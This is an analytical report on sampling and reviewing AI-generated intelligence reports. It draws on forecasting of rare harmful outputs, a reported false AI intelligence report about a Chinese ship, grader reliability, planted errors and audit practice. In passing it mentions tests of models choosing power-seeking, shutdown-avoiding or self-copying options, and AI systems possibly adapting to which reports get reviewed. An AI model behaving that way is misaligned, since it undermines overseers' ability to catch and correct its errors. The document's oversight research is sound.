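This is the agency's earlier formula with a separate failure probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that, across many queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

In their main experiments, an AI model wrote requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the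 risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model various job descriptions and had it answer multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method again forecast rare choices fairly well, but the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in more open-ended work.

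The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but a new war would give an agency's AI systems material unlike anything in last month's test. The largest experiments covered only 500 to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests behind them, and used models from 2024. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so a different random test can give a noticeably different one. The published method doesn't include a margin of error.

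Grading would be the largest obstacle. In most of the experiments, the researchers didn't have to read any answers, because they could calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's internal numbers. To estimate the probability of any useful instructions, they had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and have a computer search the million or so answers for a keyword. A keyword search can't identify an assessment that misjudges a foreign government's intentions. If the agency reran 1,000 assignments 100 times each, it would have 100,000 more reports to check. It might do better to use old cases whose answers are now known, such as cargoes that inspectors later opened, because a computer could do much of the grading.

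Testers can also search for failures deliberately, by adjusting a query repeatedly until the model misbehaves or by retraining the model to bring out a hidden tendency. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones if the testers search in the wrong place. Forecasting can also miss failures, because someone must name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

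### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described the kind of failure an agency would most want to catch. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that a report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

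Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

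The analyst first gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The format therefore made the error harder to suspect without adding evidence for the conclusion.

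Much about the case remains unclear. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination was not given either. Ynet reports that the chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government system. Accounts also differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, while Schuler and Ynet credit officials examining the analyst's report. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

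The largest gap in these accounts, for judging review, is what checks the report had passed before it circulated. A supervisor may have read and approved it, or nobody but the analyst may have read it, and those failures would call for different remedies. The accounts also leave unclear whether this was finished intelligence or closer to a raw report, and what prompted the officials to look again. They don't include how many AI-assisted reports the command had issued, so the case can't provide a failure rate.

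If the invented agency had written this report, there would have been a 99% chance that no reviewer opened it. The officials who stopped the operation had a reason to check this particular report, because they were about to act on it, but they still checked it very late.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. They wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". An agency could adopt that goal, but it could not use a random sample to show that it had met it. Even if reviewers read 1,000 reports and found no failures, 300 reports a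 month could still fall short.

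## Do reviewers recognise an error when they read one?

Most of the figures so far assume that reviewers notice the fault in every faulty report they read. Real reviewers miss some faults and object to some sound reports. Sensitivity is the share of faulty reports a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound reports a reviewer passes. An agency that doesn't know these two numbers can badly misread its sample.

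### How closely graders agree

If two people grade the same report and reach different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens, using a lightly adapted version of the scale that ODNI uses to grade reports against ICD 203. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays took two hours of training, then spent four days grading the same 64 reports. The reports were answers to invented intelligence problems that a reader could solve from the material supplied.

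The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports. It is 1 if graders agree perfectly and 0 if scores don't depend on the report. For a single grader it was 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the variation came from the graders or from chance.

Averaging several graders' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If the agreement for one grader is *r*, the standard prediction for the average of *k* graders is

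$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.37, this gives 0.64 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen. The measured values were 0.61 and 0.90. Leaving out the standard on charts and pictures raised the three-grader figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

Training may help too. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, had 41 students in London grade reports after half an hour with the scale. With three graders per report, agreement was 0.29. Another 36 students first spent 45 minutes in small groups settling on a joint grade for a practice report, and their agreement was 0.61. Their scores were also closer to those of more experienced evaluators.

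That gain is less certain than it looks. The second figure comes from ten reports, and its 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.89. The students who had practised together also then graded the same report, so if their discussions had made a whole group lenient, its scores would have looked like agreement that the report was good. Practice did not improve agreement about sources, accuracy or logic, and it made almost no difference to the reliability of people grading alone. The researchers concluded that no analyst should assess a report alone.

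ODNI already follows that advice. Two evaluators grade each report separately and then agree on a score, which a third person checks. Its evaluators also know intelligence work better than students do, although real reports are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles.

The invented agency would need 20 reviewers instead of seven to have three people grade each of its 1,000 sampled reports. Seven reviewers could grade only 333 reports this way, and if 3% of those were faulty, the interval for the error rate would widen from 2.0–4.3% to roughly 1.4–5.5%. One careful reader is probably enough for a narrow yes-or-no fault such as a false citation, but clearly not for "weak logic".

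### What a good grade measures

Graders can agree and still reward the wrong thing. After the Melbourne experiment, Marcoci and colleagues asked the graders what they thought of the scale, and several complained of box-ticking. One felt that "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", and another described a high-scoring report that had not addressed the question at all.

Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, developed these complaints into a longer critique. He warns that a tired grader may look for signs that a report separates facts from assumptions without checking whether it separates them correctly. Some standards cover several things, so a report that describes its sources meticulously but never mentions its methods gets one mark for both. Others overlap, since weighing alternative explanations is part of arguing logically. ODNI's guidance also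 has no rule for combining the marks. If a manager adds them up, a report with terrible logic can still get a high total.

This matters more when AI writes the reports, because an AI system can easily produce the headings, caveats and a paragraph on alternatives without sound analysis behind them. A human analyst who writes a section on alternatives has probably thought about some. That inference is weaker for an AI system, and a grader who relies on it will mark too generously.

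Van Gelder also thinks the scale takes too much work to use. To judge whether a report has covered the right assumptions and implications, a grader has to work them out independently, which can be as hard as writing the report. He suggests that looking for specific problems might be much quicker when the aim is only to decide whether a report is good enough. That approach would suit an agency that has an hour to review each report, and it produces errors that can be counted, which is necessary for sampling.

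A report can get a perfect grade for tradecraft and still be wrong. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) compares three measures that agencies have used: whether a report met the standards, whether its judgments proved accurate and whether it influenced a decision. ODNI normally leaves accuracy out of its grading because it is hard to establish. The scale's levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how plainly a report states its judgment, not whether the judgment is true.

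Agencies that did try to check accuracy had difficulty. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The evaluators admitted that vague drafting had given them a wide margin for error. The committee had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea. Grading the forecasts it did make could not have revealed those failures.

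An estimate's influence on policy is a poor measure of its accuracy. Riehle gives the example of a US estimate from October 1990 that correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up and that violence would follow. It had little effect on policy, partly because senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and thought they knew Yugoslavia better. A correct warning can also look wrong if a government acts on it and prevents the attack.

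In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested whether better-argued reports tend to be more accurate. They graded 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces, then searched news archives to see what had happened. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happened and 0.5625 if it didn't.

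Reports with higher grades tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.36. Forecasts that leaned one way or the other had clearly better grades on average when they came true than when they failed. Still, about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from poorly graded reports, and some well-graded reports were wrong. The trainees worked from open sources for fictional customers, so the correlation in a real agency could be quite different. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, go further, arguing that some accepted tradecraft practices, which agencies have seldom tested, may make analysis worse.

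A faultlessly reasoned report can still reach a false conclusion if its evidence is false or incomplete, for example because an informant lied or the AI system never received the decisive document. A reviewer who has the same evidence as the AI system will usually pass such a report, and may be right to do so by the standards of tradecraft.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers also miss errors they can recognise, and one reason seems to be that the errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. When the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

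*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more likely to answer "absent" when targets were rare. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change, so they apparently missed more targets because they wanted more evidence before answering "present". Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

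The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to label milder cases as bad when bad cases become rarer. Intelligence reviewers seldom hear whether they were right, so they might miss fewer errors than the laboratory figures suggest, or they might start to flag trivial faults.

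There are other reasons for caution. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean journals favoured striking results. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a medical-imaging experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, possibly because the task was easy. These experiments also used pictures rather than written reports. In one, people took about three seconds to decide that a target was absent, while the agency's reviewers have an hour per report and can follow a checklist.

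The agency's errors are rare enough for the effect to be a worry. If each report has ten citations and 3% of reports contain one false citation, a reviewer who checks every citation will find three false ones in every 1,000. That is about as rare as breast cancer among women who attend screening in North America, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four in 1,000. Serious failures are far rarer. If they occur in ten of every 100,000 reports and seven reviewers share the sample, each reviewer would see one about every six years.

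Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, could add to the problem. A person may follow a computer's wrong answer, or may fail to look for a problem because the computer raised no alarm. The Special Operations Command analyst who passed on a chatbot's account of a Chinese ship's cargo may have made the first mistake. A reviewer who has read hundreds of sound reports from the same AI system has some reason to trust the next one, which makes it tempting not to open its sources.

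It is hard to predict how many errors the agency's reviewers would miss for these reasons. A miss rate from baggage screening can't be assumed to hold for five pages of argument, so the agency would have to measure its own.

### What imperfect review does to the estimate

Suppose the true error rate is 3%, and the agency's reviewers have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. On average, their 1,000 readings would turn out like this:

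| | Faulty reports | Sound reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| Passed | 12 | 921.5 | 933.5 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 6.65% of the reports, so a manager who took every flag as correct would estimate an error rate more than twice the true one. Sound reports far outnumber faulty ones, so even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 27% of the flags are correct. The reviewers also miss 40% of the faulty reports.

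If the agency knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards. Let *p* be the true error rate, *q* the share of reports flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flags consist of real finds and false alarms:

$$q=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.0665 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 3%.

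The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.55 magnifies the chance variation in the number of flags, and the false alarms add more. The 95% interval is about 0.2% to 5.8%, compared with 2.0% to 4.3% with perfect reviewers. The agency would need about seven times as many readings to match that precision.

A small mistake about specificity distorts the estimate even more. Suppose the agency assumes 95% when the true figure is 97%. Its reviewers would flag about 4.7% of the reports, and the formula would give an error rate of −0.5%, which is impossible. If the true figure were 93%, the formula would give 6.5%. A mistake about sensitivity matters less here. If sensitivity were 50% instead of the assumed 60%, the estimate would be about 2.5%.

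When opening the source can settle whether an error is real, a second person can remove false alarms by rechecking the flagged reports. Rechecking all 67 or so would take less than half of one reviewer's month. If this removed all the false alarms and no real errors, 18 confirmed cases would remain, or 1.8% of the sample. Dividing 1.8% by the sensitivity of 60% gives 3% again, now with an interval of about 1.6% to 4.4%. Rechecking helps less with disputed judgments, because the second reader may be no more reliable than the first.

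Rechecking the flagged reports cannot find the 12 faulty reports that reviewers passed. Missed errors also weaken the earlier results on serious failures. If reviewers recognise only 60% of serious failures, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with about 500 of them a month instead of 300, and the monthly chance of catching at least one of ten falls from 9.6% to 5.8%.

### Planting known errors

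To measure sensitivity, an agency needs some reports that it already knows are faulty. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports test screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a false image of a gun or a bomb into the scan of a real bag. A screener who spots the image learns at once that it was a test, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

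The agency could do the same with text. It might take 50 sound reports, change one citation in each so that the source no longer supports the claim, and mix them into the reviewers' work. If reviewers caught 30, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. With 18 confirmed errors in 1,000 reports, that range alone would put the true error rate between 2.4% and 4.0%. The test would add 50 hours of reading, and the agency would have to make sure no altered report reached a customer.

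Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added extra displays and told them afterwards where the T was. A T appeared in half of the extra displays for some students and in all of them for the others. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common.

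But when students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. By analogy, planting false citations might help reviewers catch false citations but do little to help them catch hidden assumptions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also notes that, of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

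Planted errors must also resemble real ones if they are to measure reviewers' sensitivity accurately. A clumsy alteration may be easier to spot than an AI system's own mistakes, in which case the measured sensitivity will be too high. Copying real errors from past reports is more realistic, but the agency only has the ones that somebody found, which were probably easier to spot. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Frequent planting also makes errors common, so the result may overstate how well reviewers will do later, when they face a serious failure only once in six years.

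### Comparing two reviewers

Capture-recapture does not require anyone to invent errors. Biologists developed it to count animals they cannot see all at once. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. For the agency, two reviewers read the same reports without consulting each other. The errors one reviewer finds are used to test whether the other finds them too.

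Suppose reviewer A finds *a* faulty reports, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. If the two work independently, A should find the same share of B's errors as of all errors. A's sensitivity is then about *m/b*, and the estimated total is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{ab}{m}$$

With 30 faulty reports and a sensitivity of 60% each, A and B would each find 18, and about 11 of these would be the same reports. The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 / 11, or about 29. Between them the reviewers have found 25, so they can infer that around four or five remain. Before using the formula, they have to agree which flags are genuine, because false alarms would distort the count.

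Having two people read all 1,000 reports would take 14 reviewers instead of seven. Reading only 200 of them twice would take less work, but those 200 would contain about six faulty reports, too few for a useful estimate. Double reading won't work for serious failures, because most monthly samples contain none.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, even if the reviewers never speak, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose 15 of the 30 are obvious, so that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding them, and 15 are subtle, with a 30% chance. Each reviewer still finds 18 on average, but they now have 13 or 14 in common, mostly obvious ones, so the estimate drops to 24. Reviewers with the same training and blind spots will also overlap more than independent reviewers would, and the agency will think its review is better than it is.

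In the extreme case, both reviewers find the same 18 errors and neither could have found the other 12. The overlap is complete, so the formula gives a total of 18 and a sensitivity of 100%. Planting errors doesn't solve this problem, because the agency can plant only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. If a source was lying, or if everyone at the agency shares a mistaken assumption about a foreign leader, reviewers could find every planted error, agree completely with each other and still pass the report.

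## Which reports should reviewers read?

A random sample gives every report the same 1% chance of selection, whether it covers a grain harvest or a missile launch. Most managers would rather have reviewers read the missile report. In risk-based selection, an agency picks reports that seem more likely to be wrong, or in which an error would do more harm. This can greatly improve the odds of catching a serious failure, but only if the agency is roughly right about which reports are riskiest.

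### Sorting reports into tiers

The agency starts by sorting its reports into groups, which statisticians call strata. It could score each report on how likely an error is and how much damage one would do, then multiply the two scores. A harvest report based on good satellite data would score low on both. One informant's claim that a neighbouring country is about to attack would score high on both. (The scores could come from people, simple rules or another AI system.)

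Suppose 2,000 of the month's 100,000 reports go into a high-risk tier, and the agency uses 800 of its 1,000 readings on that tier. It still picks at random within each tier. A high-risk report then has a 40% chance of selection, and any other report has a chance of about 0.2%.

If six of the month's ten serious failures are in the high-risk tier, the average number that reviewers read is

$$6\times\frac{800}{2{,}000}+4\times\frac{200}{98{,}000}\approx 2.4$$

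Suppose 10 of 100,000 reports contain a serious error, and seven reviewers can read 1,000 reports in total. A random sample of that size would contain an average of 0.1 flawed reports, and the reviewers would have a 9.6% chance of reading at least one. Now suppose they read 800 reports from a high-priority tier of 2,000 and 200 chosen at random from the other 98,000. If six of the ten flawed reports are in the tier, the chance of reading at least one rises to about 95%. But if none are in the tier, the average number they read falls to 10 × 200/98,000, or about 0.02, which is a fifth of the average for a random sample.

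The two methods perform equally well when the tier contains 2% of the serious failures, the same as its share of the reports, so even a fairly poor risk model can help. If the tier contained just one of the ten serious failures, reviewers would read an average of 0.42 serious failures a month, four times as many as with random selection. However, serious failures are so rare that the agency may wait a long time to learn how many its tier contains.

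### Recovering the overall error rate

Suppose the reviewers also look for false citations, and find them in 80 of the 800 high-risk reports and 6 of the 200 others. That makes 86 faulty reports in 1,000 readings, or 8.6%. This is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because high-risk reports make up 80% of the readings and only 2% of the output. The agency has to weight each tier by its real size:

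$$\hat p=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h=0.02\times10\%+0.98\times3\%\approx3.1\%$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of reports in tier *h*, *N* is the total, and $\hat p_h$ is the error rate that reviewers found in that tier.

The six faulty reports outside the high-risk tier contribute nearly all of this estimate. Each represents 490 reports, while a faulty high-risk report represents 2.5. One more faulty report outside the high-risk tier would have raised the overall estimate by half a percentage point. The 95% interval is about 1.3% to 6.5%, much wider than the 2.0% to 4.3% that a random sample of 1,000 can give.

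If the agency cared only about estimating the overall rate, it would divide the readings differently. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best division in 1934:

$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_i N_iS_i}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the total number of readings, $n_h$ is the number for tier $h$, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation within that tier. For a yes-or-no error, $S_h$ equals $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the tier's error rate, and is largest when half the reports are faulty. Neyman allocation assigns more readings to tiers that are large or have error rates near one half. With error rates of 10% in the high-risk tier and 3% elsewhere, it assigns only 35 readings to the high-risk tier and 965 to the rest.

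The table compares several ways to divide the 1,000 readings. The margins of error are approximate and are for the overall rate of false citations.

| High-risk readings | Other readings | Serious failures read if the tier has six of ten | If it has none | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random sample) | About 980 | 0.1 | 0.1 | ±1.1 points |
| 35 (Neyman) | 965 | 0.14 | 0.10 | ±1.1 points |
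| 500 | 500 | 1.5 | 0.05 | ±1.5 points |
| 800 | 200 | 2.4 | 0.02 | ±2.3 points |

Neyman's method barely improves on a random sample here, because the high-risk tier is small. It helps more when large groups differ sharply. In the earlier example of 20 equal topics, one with a 22% error rate and the rest with 2%, it would put 135 readings on the bad topic and 45 or 46 on each of the others. The interval for the overall rate would be about a tenth narrower than with a random sample. The agency would have to guess the error rates in advance, perhaps from last month's results.

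An even split looks like a sensible place to start. If the risk model is good, it finds about a third fewer serious failures than the 800–200 split, but it does less damage if the model is bad.

### Choosing in proportion to the stakes

Two tiers are a crude way to represent stakes that vary widely. Auditors have a finer method, monetary-unit sampling, in which they treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. They select dollars at random and examine the invoice that each selected dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is a hundred times likelier to come up than a $100 one. If invoice *i* is worth $x_i$ and all the invoices together are worth *X*, the chance of selection with *n* picks is

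$$\pi_i=\frac{n\,x_i}{X}$$

(Any invoice worth more than *X/n* is certain to come up.)

The agency could use points instead of dollars. Suppose it gives 90,000 routine reports one point each, 9,000 more important ones ten points each, and the 1,000 most important a hundred points each, for a total of 280,000 points. With 1,000 readings, a report's chance of selection is 0.36%, 3.6% or 36%, depending on its group, and reviewers read about 321 reports from each of the two lower groups and 357 from the top one. Dollar amounts come from the accounts, but somebody has to set the point values and decide, for example, that a report for the president deserves a hundred times the attention of a routine one.

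The agency can still estimate the overall error rate by dividing each faulty report by its chance of selection. This is inverse-probability weighting:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the reports in the sample *s*, and $y_i$ is 1 if report *i* is faulty and 0 if it isn't. A faulty one-point report counts as 280 reports, and a faulty hundred-point report counts as 2.8.

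The method requires every report to have a known chance of selection above zero. If software picks the 1,000 highest-scoring reports, the other 99,000 have no chance, and no weighting can make up for that. If a manager picks reports by instinct, nobody knows what the chances were.

Monetary-unit sampling is also known to be better at finding overstated invoices than understated ones. An invoice recorded at $100 that should be $10,000 has only a small chance of selection. Similarly, a report that wrongly concludes there is no danger could get a low score because of that error.

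### How the tax authorities do it

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Its ordinary audits aim to find returns with errors, and scoring systems help choose which returns to audit. The IRS closed about 626,000 audits of individual returns in fiscal year 2022, most of them by post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. The IRS's National Research Program thoroughly audits a much smaller, largely random selection of returns to learn how taxpayers in general behave.

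The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the program since it began. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) explained that the IRS needed current data to improve its work because its last detailed study of compliance dated from the late 1980s. GAO noted that each research audit represents thousands of similar taxpayers. Similarly, one routine report represents 490 in the agency's estimate.

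These audits support conclusions about all taxpayers, including those the IRS never audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* used them to estimate that about 65% of sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business alone) under-reported their business income in 2014 and 2015, by an average of about $13,500. Ordinary audits could not have produced that estimate, because the IRS selects returns for them partly based on signs of error.

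Random audits still miss under-reporting that the examiners fail to notice. To correct for this, IRS researchers compare examiners who audit similar returns and estimate what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this correction raised estimated under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. As with the agency's paired reviewers, the result may still be too low if all the examiners overlook the same things. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns that the usual examiners had also assessed, and generally found different problems.

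The IRS has cut the research sample from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to around 4,000, citing declining resources. By the square-root rule, that makes the margin of error more than three times as wide. Random audits are probably an easy target for cuts, because many find little and their benefit is hard to see. The IRS is testing whether AI can choose a more informative sample. For tax year 2019, the IRS selected half of 8,000 returns with a new AI method and half with the traditional one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap* reports that the IRS also uses AI to find returns likely to contain errors.

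Risk scores can become outdated if random audits don't test them. GAO reviewed how the IRS chooses returns for audit and found that one scoring program included some risk scores nobody had updated since 2001. The program's main performance measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end with no change to the return. A low rate shows that the selected returns often contain errors, but it doesn't measure errors in the returns the program passed over.

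### How audit inspectors do it

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects some of each large accounting firm's audits. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). It chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, while a team that studies particular topics chose four. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) says that this selection "does not constitute a representative sample" of the firm's audits.

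The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The table combines the Big Four's results. For KPMG in 2025 and Deloitte in 2024, the counts come from published percentages.

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based picks | Deficient among random and topic-team picks |
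|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

Over the three years, the risk-based picks were deficient about twice as often as the others, so the inspectors evidently have some idea where to look, though they don't always get it right. In 2024, all the deficient audits at Deloitte were risk-based picks, but three of the ten deficient audits at PwC were not (PCAOB, 2026).

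Even the random picks can't give an overall rate of deficient work. Inspectors review only parts of each audit, and they generally concentrate on the complex parts and those where problems recur. There are also only twelve random picks per firm, and even if all twelve were sound, the firm's true deficiency rate could be as high as 22%. The PCAOB says it makes random picks to add unpredictability, which presumably discourages firms from neglecting audits that look safe.

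A deficiency rate from a risk-based sample is not a reliable estimate of the rate across all audits. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gave a rate of 39% for more than 800 audits at 171 firms, but the PCAOB had deliberately emphasised difficult cases, such as regional banks and companies involved in mergers.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the chance that luck explained the 2025 drop at 1 in 14,000. Its author doubted that all four firms improved so much at once and suspected that the regulator had become more lenient, though he called any answer speculative. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, because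 the mix of audits it inspects changes.

The invented agency would face the same puzzle if the error rate in its high-risk tier fell from 10% to 4%. The AI systems might be writing better reports, the reviewers might be missing more errors, or someone might have changed the rules so that safer reports entered the tier. A random sample drawn the same way each month would rule out the third explanation but not the second.

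### What might mark a report as risky

An intelligence agency has no ready-made measure for choosing which reports to review, as auditors have with an invoice's value or tax agencies with a return's score. It could start with what it knows about each report before anyone reads it: who will receive it, whether the subject is new, how many sources it has, whether it reverses an earlier judgment, and the AI system's stated confidence. The evidence is stronger for some of these markers than for others.

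The intended reader affects how much harm an error does more than how likely the error is. An error in a report for a commander about to board a ship can do harm within hours, while the same error in a background paper may do none. There is no obvious reason to expect more errors in reports for senior readers, so the intended reader belongs in the score for damage. It is also an unreliable marker, because people forward reports. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo circulated across the US military.

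Novelty is a plausible sign of error, since an AI system may do worse on material unlike anything its developers tested. There is a weak parallel in auditing, where at least three of the eight KPMG audits that the PCAOB (2026) found deficient were the firm's first for that client. But inspectors may have chosen many first-year audits, in which case three out of eight would be unremarkable.

The case for flagging reports with a single source is stronger. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income that employers, banks or others also report in detail to the IRS, but about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know which income the IRS can check and gain by hiding the rest, but informants can also have reasons to lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on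 one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Software that counts citations could miss such a case, since five cited reports may all repeat the same informant's claims.

If a report reverses an earlier judgment, either the AI system has made a mistake or something important has changed. A person should probably read the report in either case, and ICD 203 already requires analysts to explain changes in their judgments. But some of the worst failures come from judgments that stayed the same. The assumptions that the Shah was strong and that Iraq still had its stockpiles agreed with earlier analysis, so a rule that selected only reversals would have missed them.

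The AI system's stated confidence is the hardest marker to trust. Reviewers have good reason to read a report when the system states low confidence, but they shouldn't rely on high confidence to skip one, because the system may be confident as a result of misreading a document. The agency can test whether the marker is useful by checking a random sample of reports. If those with low stated confidence don't contain more errors than the rest, the agency should drop the marker.

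Agencies could test the other markers the same way, at least for common errors. In the running example, the error rate for false citations was 10% in the high-risk tier and 3% elsewhere, so checking that tier was a good way to find them. It might be a much worse way to find hidden assumptions or missed warnings.

### Failures that look routine

A risk model reflects failures that people have already seen or imagined, and a report with an unexpected failure may look ordinary. For example, an assessment might say that a foreign missile base shows no unusual activity, cite several sources, agree with last month's assessment and express high confidence. If the AI system overlooked a launcher, the error could be disastrous, but every risk marker except perhaps the intended reader would put the report near the bottom of the review list.

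The report on the Chinese ship is a less clear example, because its claim about nuclear components was extraordinary. A rule that flagged any report likely to prompt military action would probably have caught it.

Risk-based selection can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. If reviewers read only high-risk reports, they will find errors only in high-risk reports. The agency may take this as proof that its risk model works and adjust it to select even more reports of the same kind. The problem would be worse if the AI systems that write the reports adapted to the selection.

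The usual remedy is a random baseline, which is a part of the review budget set aside for reports picked by chance. The baseline has to cover every kind of report, including those with the lowest scores. In the running example, the 200 readings outside the high-risk tier cover the other 98,000 reports, and the random picks within the tier cover the rest. If an unexpected error affected 1% of those 98,000 reports, the 200 readings would include at least one case in about 87% of months. The agency could then add that kind of error to its risk model.

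PCAOB inspections suggest this is worth the effort. Over the three years, 18 of the 129 deficient Big Four audits came from outside the risk-based picks. If the inspectors had used only their risk criteria, they would have missed those 18, though they would have had time to inspect other risky audits.

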